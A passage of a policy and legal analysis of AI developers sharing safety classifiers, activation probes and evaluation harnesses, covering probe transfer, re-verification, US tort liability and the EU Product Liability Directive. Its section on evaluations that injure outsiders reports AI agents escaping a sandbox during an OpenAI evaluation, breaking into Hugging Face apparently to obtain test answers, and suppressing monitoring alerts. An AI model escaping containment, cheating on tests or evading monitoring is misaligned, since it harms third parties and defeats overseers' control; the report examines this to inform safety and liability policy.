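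Sharing only a detection prompt, which tells a general-purpose model what to look for, would not avoid these differences. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) tested one prompt for detecting cyber misuse on three Gemini models. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 8.6% of short harmful requests and wrongly flagged 14.1% of harmless security questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro missed 16.0% and wrongly flagged 6.7%. The cheaper Flash Lite missed 11.4% and wrongly flagged 25.5%. Error rates depend on both the prompt and the model, so A's evidence would cover only the combination that A tested.

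### Classifiers that read activations

All the classifiers so far read text. An activation probe instead reads the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. The simplest kind multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and flags the text if the total is high enough. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) explains that text monitors can be precise but add cost and delay when called often, whereas a probe uses numbers the model has already produced. Kramár and colleagues found that their best probes performed about as well as a language model used as a classifier, at less than one ten-thousandth of the cost.

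B can run a text classifier next to any model, but not A's probe. The two models may produce different quantities of numbers at each layer. Llama-3.1-8B produces 4,096 and Qwen2.5-14B produces 5,120, so a probe made for one will not fit the other. Even when the sizes match, the 300th number in one model has no particular relation to the 300th in another. *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026) compared the weights of probes trained on four model families, using a measure that is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, and found that every pair scored below 0.02 in absolute value.

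The models may still represent harm in related ways. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (Lee and Kondor, 2026) proves that if two models always give identical output scores, then under standard technical conditions their final internal states differ only by a reversible change of coordinates. If *g* converts A's coordinates to B's, *f* is A's probe, and *h* is the state of B's model, then B can use *f*(*g*⁻¹(*h*)) and get exactly the same scores as the original probe.

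Competing models do not give identical outputs, so any translation between them is approximate. Lee and Kondor carried safety probes from a Qwen model to a Mistral model without labelled examples from the Mistral model, and their method shows where the translation does not cover what the probe needs. Two competitors would probably have to share internal data to do the same. It may be simpler for A to give B its labelled examples and let B train its own probe, which often takes only a few hundred examples. But A would then have shared a dataset, and B would have to test the new probe from the beginning.

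Components transfer more easily between closely related models. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes on four base models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each. The probes ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones about as well as they had on the base models. However, a threshold that caught 90% of the harmful prompts in one test set caught only 19–34% in another. Companies that build on the same open-weights model could therefore share a probe if each set its own threshold.

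Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, also found that a threshold can fail while ranking holds up, in their case when they kept a probe fixed and updated the model under it. They set the threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts. In the worst case, the rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, though the probe's ability to rank prompts hardly changed. In B's example, that would be about 1.5 million false alarms a day. In the nine cases where they tried it, resetting the threshold on stored harmless prompts brought false alarms back to the target without new labels, but an adopter that checks only the ranking won't know the threshold needs resetting.

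The same threshold can flag a different share of prompts when the users change, even if the model stays the same. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) set one detector to flag 5% of curated prompts. On real users' prompts, it flagged between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on the model. Two classifiers with the same overall refusal rate can also burden different customers. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes Anthropic classifiers that each refused 0.1% of a public collection of real conversations. At that setting, a probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than a separate text classifier did, which would matter a great deal to B's laboratories.

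Prompt length is another problem. One of Kramár and colleagues' probes, trained only on short prompts, wrongly flagged 1.1% of short harmless prompts and 82% of very long ones. Other probe designs performed much better on long prompts. Training on long prompts also worked, but was 22 times as expensive.

### A credit table for A's classifier

If A's biological-weapons classifier reads only text, an aviation-style credit table for it might look like this:

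| What B wants to establish | Credit | Assumption of use | Left to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The classifier is the version A tested | Full | B changes nothing | Nothing, once it has confirmed that the files match |
| The training labels follow A's harm policy | Full | B accepts that policy | Nothing, once it has compared the policies |
| The classifier gives the scores A reported on A's examples | Partial | Same input format and settings | Rerun the examples on its own computers |
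| It catches harmful requests | Partial | Similar users, languages and request lengths | Test at least 59 fresh cases for a 5% limit, and more where its users differ |
| It rarely flags harmless requests | Partial | Similar users and subjects | Count flags in a random sample of its own traffic |
| The threshold suits the product | None | None | Choose one, given what misses and false alarms cost B |
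| It works on the replies of B's model | None | None | Test it on those replies |
| Blocking, review and logging work together | None | None | All of the testing |

Adopters should check the input format separately because it is easy to get wrong. The download page for OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b* says that the model works correctly only with "harmony", OpenAI's message format. An adopter that used another format could get poor results even if the classifier itself were good.

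The last row needs testing because components that work separately can fail together. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) describes a hypothetical workplace support chatbot. An employee writes that they feel overwhelmed, and the system adds their recent messages about deadlines and late nights. An outside classifier labels this a mental health crisis, and the company ends up with a formal report about a moment of stress. Each company sees only its own part of the system, so A could not have tested for this in advance.

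If A's classifier were a probe, B would lose nearly all the credit in the table. B could still use A's labels, but A's test results would describe a component that B can't run.

### Why the same harness can give different scores

A harness is easier to transfer than a classifier, and so is the evidence that its scoring code works. If the code correctly marks a stored set of answers at developer A, it will mark the same answers correctly at developer B, as long as B doesn't change the code. But the score also depends on how B sets up the test.

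The wording around a question can have a large effect on accuracy. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* also tested five classifiers with seven prompt templates. Accuracy varied between templates by 1.0 percentage point for the most stable classifier and by 20.7 for the least stable. The amount of reasoning also affects scores. On the general-knowledge exam in OpenAI's technical report, the average score of gpt-oss-120b, the general-purpose model underlying the larger safeguard model, rose from 74.1% at low reasoning effort to 81.3% at high effort. Two laboratories could therefore report different scores for the same model, both correct, if they used different effort levels.

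Scoring code can misread a model's output for mundane reasons. OpenAI's exam covered 14 languages, so its code searched for translations of the word "Answer" and stripped out formatting. Code that looked only for the English word could mark correct answers wrong. *RefusalBench* (2026) tested whether 19 models refuse biology prompts and found that searching for typical refusal phrases missed some refusals that a panel of judges had identified. Refusals from Anthropic's models arrived as a signal from a content filter. The researchers counted these signals as refusals, but a harness built to read only text might have recorded them as errors.

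Tool access and the sandbox, the closed environment in which a model runs code, matter most when the test measures what an agent can do. Without its tools for running code, the model that xAI tested on 40 hacking puzzles would have had to work out what a program does by reasoning alone. A sandbox with no internet connection can stop a model from installing software it needs, and a model that needs 40 minutes to solve a puzzle fails if the limit is 30. Each of the 40 puzzles is worth 2.5 points, so a few such failures would noticeably lower the score. When the test is for a dangerous capability, a low score caused by a bad setup is worse than no score because it can be mistaken for evidence that the model is safe.

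Changing the tasks can affect scores more than changing any of these settings. OpenAI gave the larger safeguard model two sets of requests for non-violent illicit advice. It avoided unsafe answers on 99.1% of the standard set, but on only 67.4% of a harder set built to resemble real conversations. B should therefore compare its scores with A's only if both used the same tasks and settings. B can check its setup by running an open-weights model that A has already tested. If B gets roughly A's score, the setup is probably right. B can do this at little cost and without anybody's permission.

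### How far re-verification explains in-house tools

The amount of retesting a component needs on a new model explains fairly well why developers share some components more than others. Harnesses need little retesting, and developers share them. Text classifiers need much more. Probes barely transfer between models, and they also take the least compute to run, so a developer that wants low-compute monitoring has a good technical reason to train its own.

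For text classifiers the explanation is weaker, because B would have to do most of the same tests on a classifier it built itself. It would still need fresh harmful cases, a threshold and a check of the whole system. If an expert needs two hours to write and check each case, 299 cases take about 600 hours, or 15 weeks for one person. That is a serious expense for a small company, but not for one that handles ten million conversations a day. In avionics, an adopter saves a lot because it can inherit the supplier's tests. B inherits fewer tests and so saves less, but borrowing should still be cheaper than building unless A's classifier needs extensive repairs.

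Performance may be a better technical reason than the cost of testing for large developers to build their own classifiers. OpenAI's internal tool beat its published models on the multi-policy test, and OpenAI says that a classifier trained on plenty of good examples can also beat those models. A large developer has the traffic and staff to build such a classifier. The organisations that have publicly tried a shared one are smaller, such as Wikimedia, and have more to gain from it.

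Neither reason explains why B would not run A's text classifier alongside its own. If B flags a conversation whenever either classifier does, adding A's can't increase the number of misses. B would mainly have to measure the extra false alarms, which is the easy part of the testing, and pay to run a second classifier. If each caught 80% of harmful requests and their mistakes were unrelated, together they would catch 96%. The real gain would probably be smaller, because *Constitutional Classifiers++* found that two text classifiers tend to make more similar mistakes than a text classifier and a probe. But even a modest gain could be worth having for biological weapons, so the burden of re-verification can't explain why there is no known case among leading developers.

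## Who is liable in the United States when a shared component fails

Fear of a lawsuit might explain why B avoids A's classifier if the cost of retesting doesn't. Suppose the classifier misses a malicious request in the laboratory product, people fall ill as a result, and one of them sues. The malicious user is the most to blame but probably has little money, so the victim also sues A, B and the business that runs the laboratory product.

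All three companies will argue that the user's crime caused the harm. Courts sometimes accept this defence, but rarely when the crime is the danger the defendant should have guarded against, as when a landlord leaves a lock broken and a burglar gets in. B installed the classifier because it expected such requests, so it would struggle to argue that this one was unforeseeable.

Who is liable depends partly on the state, because liability for injuries is mostly state law. Courts in many states follow the Restatements, summaries of the law written by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, professors and lawyers.

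### When the supplier of a component is liable

Section 5 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* makes the supplier of a component liable for harm caused by the finished product in two situations. In one, the component itself is defective and the defect causes the harm. In the other, the component may be sound, but the supplier substantially participates in building it into the product, the combination makes the product defective, and that defect causes the harm. Outside these situations, a company that makes a good valve is not liable for harm caused by a boiler that another company designed badly.

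Suppose A's classifier misses 5% of harmful requests on A's traffic but 20% on B's. A will argue that the classifier is not defective and that B misapplied it. The argument is much stronger if A told B which users and languages it had tested. If A knew of a weakness and didn't disclose it, the plaintiff can claim that A failed to warn. A list of known problems, like the one the FAA requires from avionics suppliers, would help A in court.

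If A's engineers help B choose a threshold and test the classifier on B's traffic, they make a failure less likely, but under the rule on participation they also make A more likely to be liable for the finished product.

A federal court has applied these rules to an AI company. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations with chatbots on the Character.AI app. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, its two founders, and Google, where the founders had worked on an earlier chatbot model called LaMDA. Google replied that it had neither made nor distributed the app. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida refused to dismiss the claim that Google was liable as the maker of a component part (*Megan Garcia v. Character Technologies*, 2025).

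Conway reasoned that Google had not supplied a component if Character Technologies had merely used technology similar to what Google had made public. But Garcia also alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app's design, and that the app could not have existed without Google's specialised computing services. Conway found that this was enough to allege substantial participation. She contrasted it with an earlier case in which a seat maker had designed car seats with the car company but had not substantially participated in integrating them.

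By this reasoning, a developer that publishes only its approach to building a classifier, as Anthropic promised to do with its nuclear classifier, has probably not supplied a component to anyone who copies the approach. Ordinary joint design work may not create liability either. The ruling does not address the case where B downloads A's actual classifier and never speaks to A. A would then have supplied the component that failed but had no part in integrating it, so the plaintiff would have to prove that the classifier itself was defective.

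Conway also treated the app as a product to the extent that Garcia's claims arose from its design rather than the ideas the chatbots expressed. Her examples of design included the lack of age checks and of a way for users to exclude indecent content. A missing or faulty filter could therefore make a chatbot defective under strict liability. American courts are still deciding case by case whether software is a product, a question the European Union has answered by statute.

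Conway also let an aiding and abetting claim go ahead. The claim requires actual knowledge of the wrongdoing, and Garcia pointed to internal Google research on the dangers of its models. Services open to everyone don't count as substantial assistance, but Conway found that Google had tailored its services to Character Technologies. A supplier that releases one version to everybody is safer on this point than one that customises its classifier for B.

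Conway had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true, and Google disputed them. Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* reports that a spokesperson said Google had not created, designed or managed the app "or any component part of it". The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before a trial, so no jury decided whether Google had supplied a component. The ruling does not bind other courts, but it gives plaintiffs' lawyers a model for suing a company further up the supply chain.

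### When a supplier or certifier takes on a duty to strangers

A plaintiff who can't show that a product was defective can instead claim negligent undertaking. Under section 324A of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, someone who agrees to provide a service to another, even for free, may owe a duty of care to third parties whom the service should protect. The plaintiff must show that carelessness caused physical harm and that one of three conditions is met: the carelessness increased the risk, the defendant had taken over a duty that the recipient of the service owed to the victim, or the harm happened because the recipient or the victim relied on the service.

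If A runs the classifier on its own servers, updates it weekly and tells B that it needs no other protection, A looks a lot like someone who has taken over B's duty. It is harder to argue that A undertook anything for B if A only posts a file online. The rule may therefore discourage maintenance, although an unmaintained classifier is more dangerous. A can reduce its risk of liability by requiring B to run its own tests and keep other safeguards, because B then relies on A less.

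Plaintiffs have begun to bring negligent undertaking claims against AI developers. The complaint in *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), filed in San Francisco in June, includes negligent undertaking as a separate count alongside strict product liability and ordinary negligence. The case concerns OpenAI's own product, but the same claim would also fit a supplier of safety components, because its business is protecting other companies' users and the public.

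Certifiers face this kind of claim too. AI has no equivalent of the FAA, so a private assessor might have to vouch for A's classifier. American courts disagree about whether certifiers and trade associations owe the public a duty. In *Hempstead v. General Fire Extinguisher Corp.* (1967), a federal court in Delaware let a claim proceed against Underwriters Laboratories, which had tested and approved the design of a fire extinguisher that exploded. In *Hanberry v. Hearst Corp.* (1969), a California appeals court allowed a woman who slipped in shoes carrying the *Good Housekeeping* seal to sue the magazine's publisher for negligent misrepresentation, but not under strict liability.

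Courts disagreed most clearly in two cases about much the same decision by the American Association of Blood Banks. In 1984, before a direct test for HIV was available, the association did not recommend that its members screen donors with a substitute test. Patients caught HIV from transfusions and sued the association. New Jersey's Supreme Court held in *Snyder v. American Association of Blood Banks* (1996) that the association owed them a duty, since it had sought responsibility for the safety of the blood supply and blood banks followed its standards. A California appeals court found no duty in *N.N.V. v. American Association of Blood Banks* (1999), partly because the science had been unsettled.

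In *Bailey v. Edward Hines Lumber Co.* (1999), an Illinois court also found no duty. The defendant was a trade body that gave advice on bracing roof trusses, which builders were free to ignore. Control explains much of the difference between the New Jersey and Illinois cases. An industry body that publishes advice on classifiers would have a fairly good defence, but one whose approval decides whether B can launch would have a weaker defence and would need enough money or insurance to cover the greater risk of liability.

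### Why the adopter stays responsible

B cannot avoid liability by blaming A. In *MacPherson v. Buick Motor Co.* (1916), a wheel with defective spokes collapsed and injured the driver. Buick had bought the wheel from a reputable supplier, but New York's highest court held Buick responsible because it could have found the defect by inspecting the wheel. Applying the harsher rule of strict liability in *Vandermark v. Ford Motor Co.* (1964), California's Supreme Court held that the maker of a finished car cannot avoid liability by tracing the defect to a part that another company supplied. If a court treats B's model as a product, B is liable for a defect in A's classifier as if B had written the classifier.

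This can be hard on an adopter. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) gives three reasons why a company at the end of an AI supply chain may not know the risks it has taken on. Its suppliers may keep what they know about risks to themselves, probably to protect commercial confidentiality. The suppliers may not know that they have created a risk. Or the risk may arise only when several companies' technologies interact. Reed and colleagues, who are writing about British and European regulation, would still leave the user of the AI primarily responsible, while holding suppliers to account according to their contribution, knowledge and control.

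B can try to recover some of the money from A. If no contract covers this, a court may divide the loss according to fault, under rules that differ between states. In California, a negligent defendant may have to pay all of the victim's economic losses, such as medical bills, but only its own share of the damages for pain and suffering. If A is bankrupt, B could therefore end up paying part of A's share.

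A contract can make B's position better or worse. An indemnity from A requires A to reimburse B for losses, perhaps including legal costs. A liability cap limits what A owes B, often to the fees B paid over the previous year. CrowdStrike, the security company whose faulty update crashed millions of computers in 2024, pointed to its cap when Delta Air Lines threatened to sue. If A provides the component for free, a cap based on fees prevents B from recovering any money from A.

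Neither clause affects the injured woman, who signed no contract and can still sue both companies for the full amount. An indemnity from A covers only what A can pay. Courts won't enforce every cap. In California, for example, a company cannot use one to limit its liability for harm it causes wilfully.

### The adoption choice in numbers

The following figures are illustrative. Building a classifier costs B $8 million a year, and adopting A's costs $2 million, including B's own tests. B's own classifier would have a 1% chance each year of causing a serious failure, which would cost B $500 million.

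Building therefore has an expected cost of $13 million a year, which is $8 million for development plus $5 million for the risk of failure (1% of $500 million). If A's classifier has a yearly failure probability *p* and B can recover nothing from A, adopting it has an expected cost of $2 million plus *p* × $500 million. The two costs are equal when *p* is 2.2%. Above that, adopting has the higher expected cost, even though it saves $6 million on development.

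If B can recover *R* million dollars from A after a failure, adopting is cheaper as long as

*p* < (8 − 2 + 0.01 × 500) / (500 − *R*) = 11 / (500 − *R*)

| What B recovers from A after a failure | Adopting loses once *p* exceeds |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.2% |
| $2 million, a typical cap if the whole adoption cost were A's fee | 2.2% |
| $50 million | 2.4% |
| $250 million | 4.4% |
| $400 million | 11% |
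| All $500 million | No limit |

Recourse under an ordinary cap barely changes B's decision. It has to reach hundreds of millions of dollars to matter much, and few suppliers apart from the largest developers could pay that. Even full recourse mostly moves the loss to A. At a failure probability of 1%, indemnifying B for the whole $500 million would cost A an average of $5 million a year for each adopter. If A charged B a fair price for the indemnity, B's total cost would go back to $2 million plus *p* × $500 million, and the threshold would return to 2.2%.

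A priced indemnity can still be useful, because A knows its classifier better than B does. If A believes that *p* is 1% and B fears that it is 4%, A can offer the indemnity for $5 million. B then pays $7 million in total, compared with $13 million to build its own classifier. If a supplier refuses to sell an indemnity at any reasonable price, that may be a sign that it doubts its own classifier, but it may also just be afraid of one enormous loss.

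The yearly failure probability depends on the classifier's miss rate, which B can measure. Suppose B's own classifier would miss 5% of harmful requests and every miss is equally likely to end in disaster. Adopting A's classifier then costs less than building one as long as A's misses fewer than about 11% of harmful requests on B's traffic. At a miss rate of 20%, adopting would cost about $22 million a year, far more than building. If A's classifier caught all of 26 independent test cases, B could be 95% confident that its miss rate was below 11%, but a classifier that misses 5% would pass that test only about a quarter of the time.

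The size of the possible loss matters more to B's decision than the saving. Without recourse, the highest failure probability B could accept from A's classifier is 1%, the probability for B's own, plus $6 million divided by the loss. That limit is 13% for a $50 million failure. For a $5 billion failure it is 1.12%, so A's classifier would have to be almost exactly as reliable as B's. This is a decent reason for developers to share detectors of sexual images more readily than detectors of biological weapons. However, it applies only when the shared classifier is less reliable, because if the two are equally reliable, B saves $6 million by adopting A's, whatever a failure costs.

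### The risk of ignoring a safeguard

B also takes a legal risk if it ignores A's classifier. In March 1928, two tugs towing coal barges to New York each lost a barge in a gale off New Jersey. Neither tug, one of them the *T.J. Hooper*, had a working radio receiver that could have picked up the storm warnings. Most tug owners didn't supply radios at the time, but in 1932 Judge Learned Hand of the federal appeals court in New York held the two tugs' owners liable because radios were cheap and useful. He wrote that a whole industry "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices".

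Under *The T.J. Hooper*, B can't defend itself merely by showing that other AI developers also rely on their own classifiers. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Hand gave a rough test under which leaving out a precaution is negligent if the precaution would have cost less than the harm it prevents multiplied by the probability of that harm. If B has its own classifier, running A's alongside it costs another $2 million in the example. The second classifier is worth having if it lowers the yearly chance of a $500 million failure from 1% to below 0.6%, which means preventing more than two in five of the failures that B's own classifier would allow.

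The plaintiff would also have to prove that A's classifier would have prevented her injury. This is often hard to prove about a missing precaution, but it is fairly easy when the precaution is a published classifier. If B kept a record of the malicious request, her expert can run A's classifier on it. A flag would be strong evidence against B, while a miss would help B, because adding A's classifier would have made no difference. B's lawyers can run the same test before trial, and B's engineers can run it before anyone is hurt.

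*The T.J. Hooper* does not require B to adopt any particular product. B has a good defense if its own classifier performs as well as A's, or if it tried A's and found that it blocked too many legitimate biologists. B's defense is weakest if it never looked at A's.

### How safety tools create evidence

A classifier or monitor leaves a record of what it flagged, and a plaintiff can ask for that record. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, killed himself in April 2025 after long conversations with ChatGPT about suicide. In *Matthew Raine and Maria Raine v. OpenAI*, his parents sued for strict product liability and negligence, among other claims. OpenAI's systems had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content, according to Fortune (2025). The law firm Tyson & Mendes, summarising the parents' complaint, adds that the systems flagged messages in real time and were more than 90% confident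 about some of them.

The parents argue that OpenAI could have stopped the conversations and chose not to. They allege that it used the same kind of technology to block requests for copyrighted material, Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* reports. OpenAI denies responsibility for the death. The suit is one of many, and the San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) counts 33 coordinated cases. The families were still fighting them at the start of December 2026, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*.

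The flags let the parents argue that OpenAI noticed the danger and did nothing, rather than only that it should have noticed. Detecting less would be dangerous, and it would also be a poor strategy for a developer, because a plaintiff could then cite *The T.J. Hooper*. It is safer to install a classifier only with a plan for acting on its alerts. For B, this means blocking the request or paying reviewers, which is a cost of adoption that A's price does not include.

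Sharing a component can give plaintiffs more evidence. If A hosts the classifier, its alerts about B's users are on A's servers, and a plaintiff may argue that A also knew of the danger. A's list of known weaknesses could also be used as evidence against B if B read it and switched the classifier on anyway. In federal court, a plaintiff generally can't use a repair made after an injury to prove negligence or a defect, so A can fix the classifier after a failure without admitting fault. This rule doesn't protect alerts and bug reports from before the injury.

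### Evaluations that injure outsiders

A faulty evaluation harness can harm third parties as well as produce a misleading score. In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation escaped an environment meant to isolate them from the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face concluded that the agents were trying to get the test answers. In a letter to OpenAI that August, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) also described the aim as cheating on OpenAI's safety evaluation.

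California sued OpenAI on 16 November. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that about 700 agents took part in the attack over roughly two and a half days and accessed five customer datasets. In *The People of the State of California v. OpenAI Foundation*, the California Attorney General argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. OpenAI says it learned of the attack from Hugging Face.

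California is suing OpenAI for unfair competition, which covers misleading the public about safety, and public nuisance, which covers interference with rights that a whole community shares. Neither claim requires an injured person to sue. An OpenAI spokesperson told the Associated Press that the state was singling the company out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

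The penalties could be small or very large, depending on how a court counts violations. California is seeking $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. OpenAI has acknowledged more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing. If each incident counted as one violation, the penalties for 80 of them would total $400,000 across both defendants. If each user who saw a misleading statement counted, the total could be far larger. California also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged violations and change its practices under a court order. A supplier's indemnity might cover some of the money, but OpenAI would have to comply with the order itself.

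Suppose A had written the faulty environment and B had run its agents in it. A could be liable for a defective component, but the state's argument would apply mainly to B, which chose the models, removed their safeguards for the test and was supposed to be watching. B should therefore test whether a borrowed sandbox can contain B's strongest model, even if A's weaker models never escaped.

The case also weakens the idea that lower legal risk explains why developers share harnesses more than classifiers. A harness that runs capable agents can expose a developer to a major lawsuit. Most of the known sharing happened before July 2026, so it is too early to tell whether developers will become more cautious about each other's sandboxes.

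California's case also relies on OpenAI's own disclosures. Boone reports that the state cited OpenAI's announcement that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts, and its later research, which found that more capable models are harder to supervise. Publishing such findings helps other developers but also gives a company's opponents material to use against it. Saying less is risky too, since the state accuses OpenAI of publicly disclosing only 27 of the 80-odd incidents.

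### A legal shield for suppliers

Lawsuits have already driven suppliers out of a market in American medicine. In the 1980s, the company Vitek made jaw implants that contained a few cents' worth of Teflon from the chemical company DuPont. The implants broke down inside patients. Vitek went bankrupt in 1990, so many patients sued DuPont. DuPont won nearly all of these cases, since Teflon was a sound material with many uses and Vitek had designed the implant. But DuPont spent tens of millions of dollars defending itself, and in 1993 it announced it would stop selling materials for permanent implants. Other suppliers withdrew as well, and makers of heart valves and artificial blood vessels feared shortages.

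Congress responded with the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act of 1998. Congress found that courts had very rarely held suppliers liable, but that litigation cost far more than suppliers could earn from selling the materials. The Act lets a supplier have the case against it dismissed before most of the expensive exchange of evidence, unless it also made or sold the implant or failed to meet the contract's specifications. The patient can still sue the manufacturer. After a judgment, a court can bring the supplier back into the case if its negligence or deliberate wrongdoing helped cause the harm and the patient is unlikely to recover in full from the other defendants. The manufacturer can also ask the court to bring the supplier back, to reduce its own share of the liability.

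There is a reasonable case for a similar shield for suppliers of AI safety components. A supplier that gives a classifier away has even less to gain than DuPont did, and one trial could cost it more than building the classifier did. The victim would keep her claim against B, which earns money from the product and can test the classifier in its own system. Suppliers could also help adopters with integration without worrying about liability for substantial participation.

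But AI suppliers have not left the market. OpenAI, Anthropic, Uber and Perplexity have all released safety components without a liability shield, and none appears to have faced a lawsuit over another company's use of one. Teflon was a general-purpose material, whereas A designed its classifier to stop the harm that occurred and knows far more about its weaknesses than B does. Immunity would give A less reason to look for and disclose those weaknesses. It is also harder to tell whether a classifier meets its specifications than whether a plastic does, unless A and B write error rates into their contract. The FDA reviews implants before surgeons use them, but no agency does this for B's model. If B went bankrupt as Vitek did, a full shield would leave the victims with nobody to pay them.

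The case against a broad shield is stronger for now. If suppliers start to withdraw, Congress could follow the 1998 Act by letting suppliers out of lawsuits early and allowing negligent ones to be brought back in. It could limit this treatment to suppliers that disclose known weaknesses and warn adopters about new ones. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes compensating people for a harm from correcting it and from preventing it. A shield could relieve A of most of the responsibility for compensation while leaving it responsible for correction and prevention.

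A and B can agree by contract on who pays, without waiting for Congress to act. B can promise to cover A's legal costs and damages if a third party sues over B's use of the classifier, except where A hid a known flaw. Suppliers usually indemnify their customers, but the reverse makes sense here because A charges nothing and B would probably be the main defendant anyway.

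## Open-source licences and European product law

A supplier that publishes its classifier online may never speak to B, so the licence is often the only agreement between them. Apache 2.0, which OpenAI uses for gpt-oss-safeguard and Uber uses for ADR, has three clauses on who is responsible when the software fails.

Section 7 supplies the software "as is", without warranties, and makes the adopter solely responsible for deciding whether it is suitable. If A's classifier misses 20% of harmful requests on B's traffic, B can't argue that A promised better. Under section 8, contributors to the software owe the adopter no damages, even if they were negligent. Both clauses apply only as far as the law allows, and section 8 gives deliberate and grossly negligent acts as examples of exceptions. In Germany, nobody can exclude liability for deliberate harm in advance, so A might still be liable to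 B if A hid a flaw on purpose.

Section 9 lets anyone who redistributes the software charge for support, a warranty or an indemnity. The seller makes these promises only on its own behalf and must protect the original authors from any resulting claims. Another company could therefore test A's free classifier and sell B a guarantee that it works, without adding to A's risk.

The licence does not bind the woman who falls ill, because she never used the permissions it grants. Section 8 limits only the developers' liability to "You", which the licence defines as whoever uses those permissions. Her right to sue in the European Union is about to become much stronger.

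### Software as a product

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985. It makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products, and Article 4(1) lists software as a product. The preamble extends the definition to AI systems and to software that customers use over the internet, so the directive covers both A's classifier and B's chatbot.

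The new rules cover products that a company first supplies or uses in the EU after 8 December 2026. The original text said after 9 December, which left products launched on the 9th under neither the old directive nor the new one. A correction in May 2026 fixed this. Older products stay under the old rules, probably including the version of gpt-oss-safeguard that OpenAI published in October 2025.

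Only natural persons can claim, and Article 6 limits their claims to death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property that isn't used purely for professional purposes, and the loss of private data. If an AI agent broke into a company's servers, as happened to Hugging Face, the company would have to sue under other laws.

A product is defective under Article 7 if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. Article 7(2)(i) is especially important for classifiers and monitors because it requires courts to take into account any failure to prevent damage by a product whose whole purpose is to prevent it. The European Parliament and Council give the example of a smoke alarm. One missed request does not automatically make A's classifier defective, because courts must consider all the circumstances. But A can hardly argue that catching such requests was outside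 the classifier's purpose.

Publishing a list of known weaknesses may protect A less than it would in the United States. Courts take instructions and labelling into account, but according to the preamble, warnings alone can't make an otherwise defective product safe.

The Directive also makes a defect easier to prove. Once a claim is plausible, a court can order A to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets, and will presume a defect if A fails to comply (Articles 9 and 10). If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the victim need only show that a defect, or its link to her injury, is likely. The preamble gives machine learning as an example. A and B will need evidence to rebut these presumptions.

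A company whose product was defective also gains little by arguing that a malicious user caused the harm, because under Article 13(1) a third party's act does not reduce the company's liability.

### How A and B share liability

Article 8 makes B liable for its own product, including for damage caused by a defective component that B built into it. A is liable too if its classifier was defective and made B's product defective. Under Article 12(1), the victim can collect the full amount from either company.

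A has some defences under Article 11. It is not liable if the defect comes from the design of B's product or from B's instructions, such as a request for a threshold that lets half of harmful requests through. A can also argue that nobody could have discovered the flaw given the state of scientific knowledge. The test is the most advanced knowledge available anywhere, so this defence might cover a new way of fooling classifiers but not one that researchers have already published. Finland does not plan to allow it.

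Manufacturers can usually avoid liability for defects that arise after they release a product. Article 11(2) removes this defence where the defect is due to software still within the manufacturer's control, or to a lack of updates needed to keep it safe. A manufacturer that can supply updates counts as having control. A may therefore be liable if attackers learn to get past the classifier and A could have fixed it but did not. However, the Directive does not oblige A to issue updates, and A is generally not liable if B fails to install one that A supplied.

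B takes on more responsibility if it changes the classifier. Under Article 8(2), a company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control becomes the manufacturer of the modified version. Retraining A's classifier on different harms could qualify. But modifications that A "authorises or consents to" are within A's control, and Apache 2.0 permits everyone to modify the code. Courts will have to decide whether this general permission counts as consent. It would be odd if it did, because A would then be liable for changes it had never seen.

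Article 15 prevents companies from limiting by contract what they owe the victim, and prevents countries from capping the amount. Germany's old law capped a manufacturer's total liability for personal injuries from one defect at €85 million. The government's bill, published by the Bundestag, drops the cap. Its removal matters for a classifier meant to stop biological weapons, since a single failure could injure thousands of people.

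### Three ways to release the same classifier

Suppose first that A is a nonprofit and publishes the classifier for free. Article 2(2) exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied "outside the course of a commercial ...", and the preamble generally treats nonprofits as non-commercial. If B builds the classifier into a paid product, B alone is liable under the Directive. A victim could still sue A for negligence, because Article 2(4) leaves other national liability rules in place.

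If A is instead a company that sells AI services, it may or may not qualify for the same exemption. If A sells the classifier with support, it loses the exemption and is liable alongside B.

| Version of A's classifier | Is A liable to the victim under the Directive? | Is B? | Can B recover from A? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free, from a nonprofit | No | Yes | Not under the Directive, and the licence probably blocks other claims |
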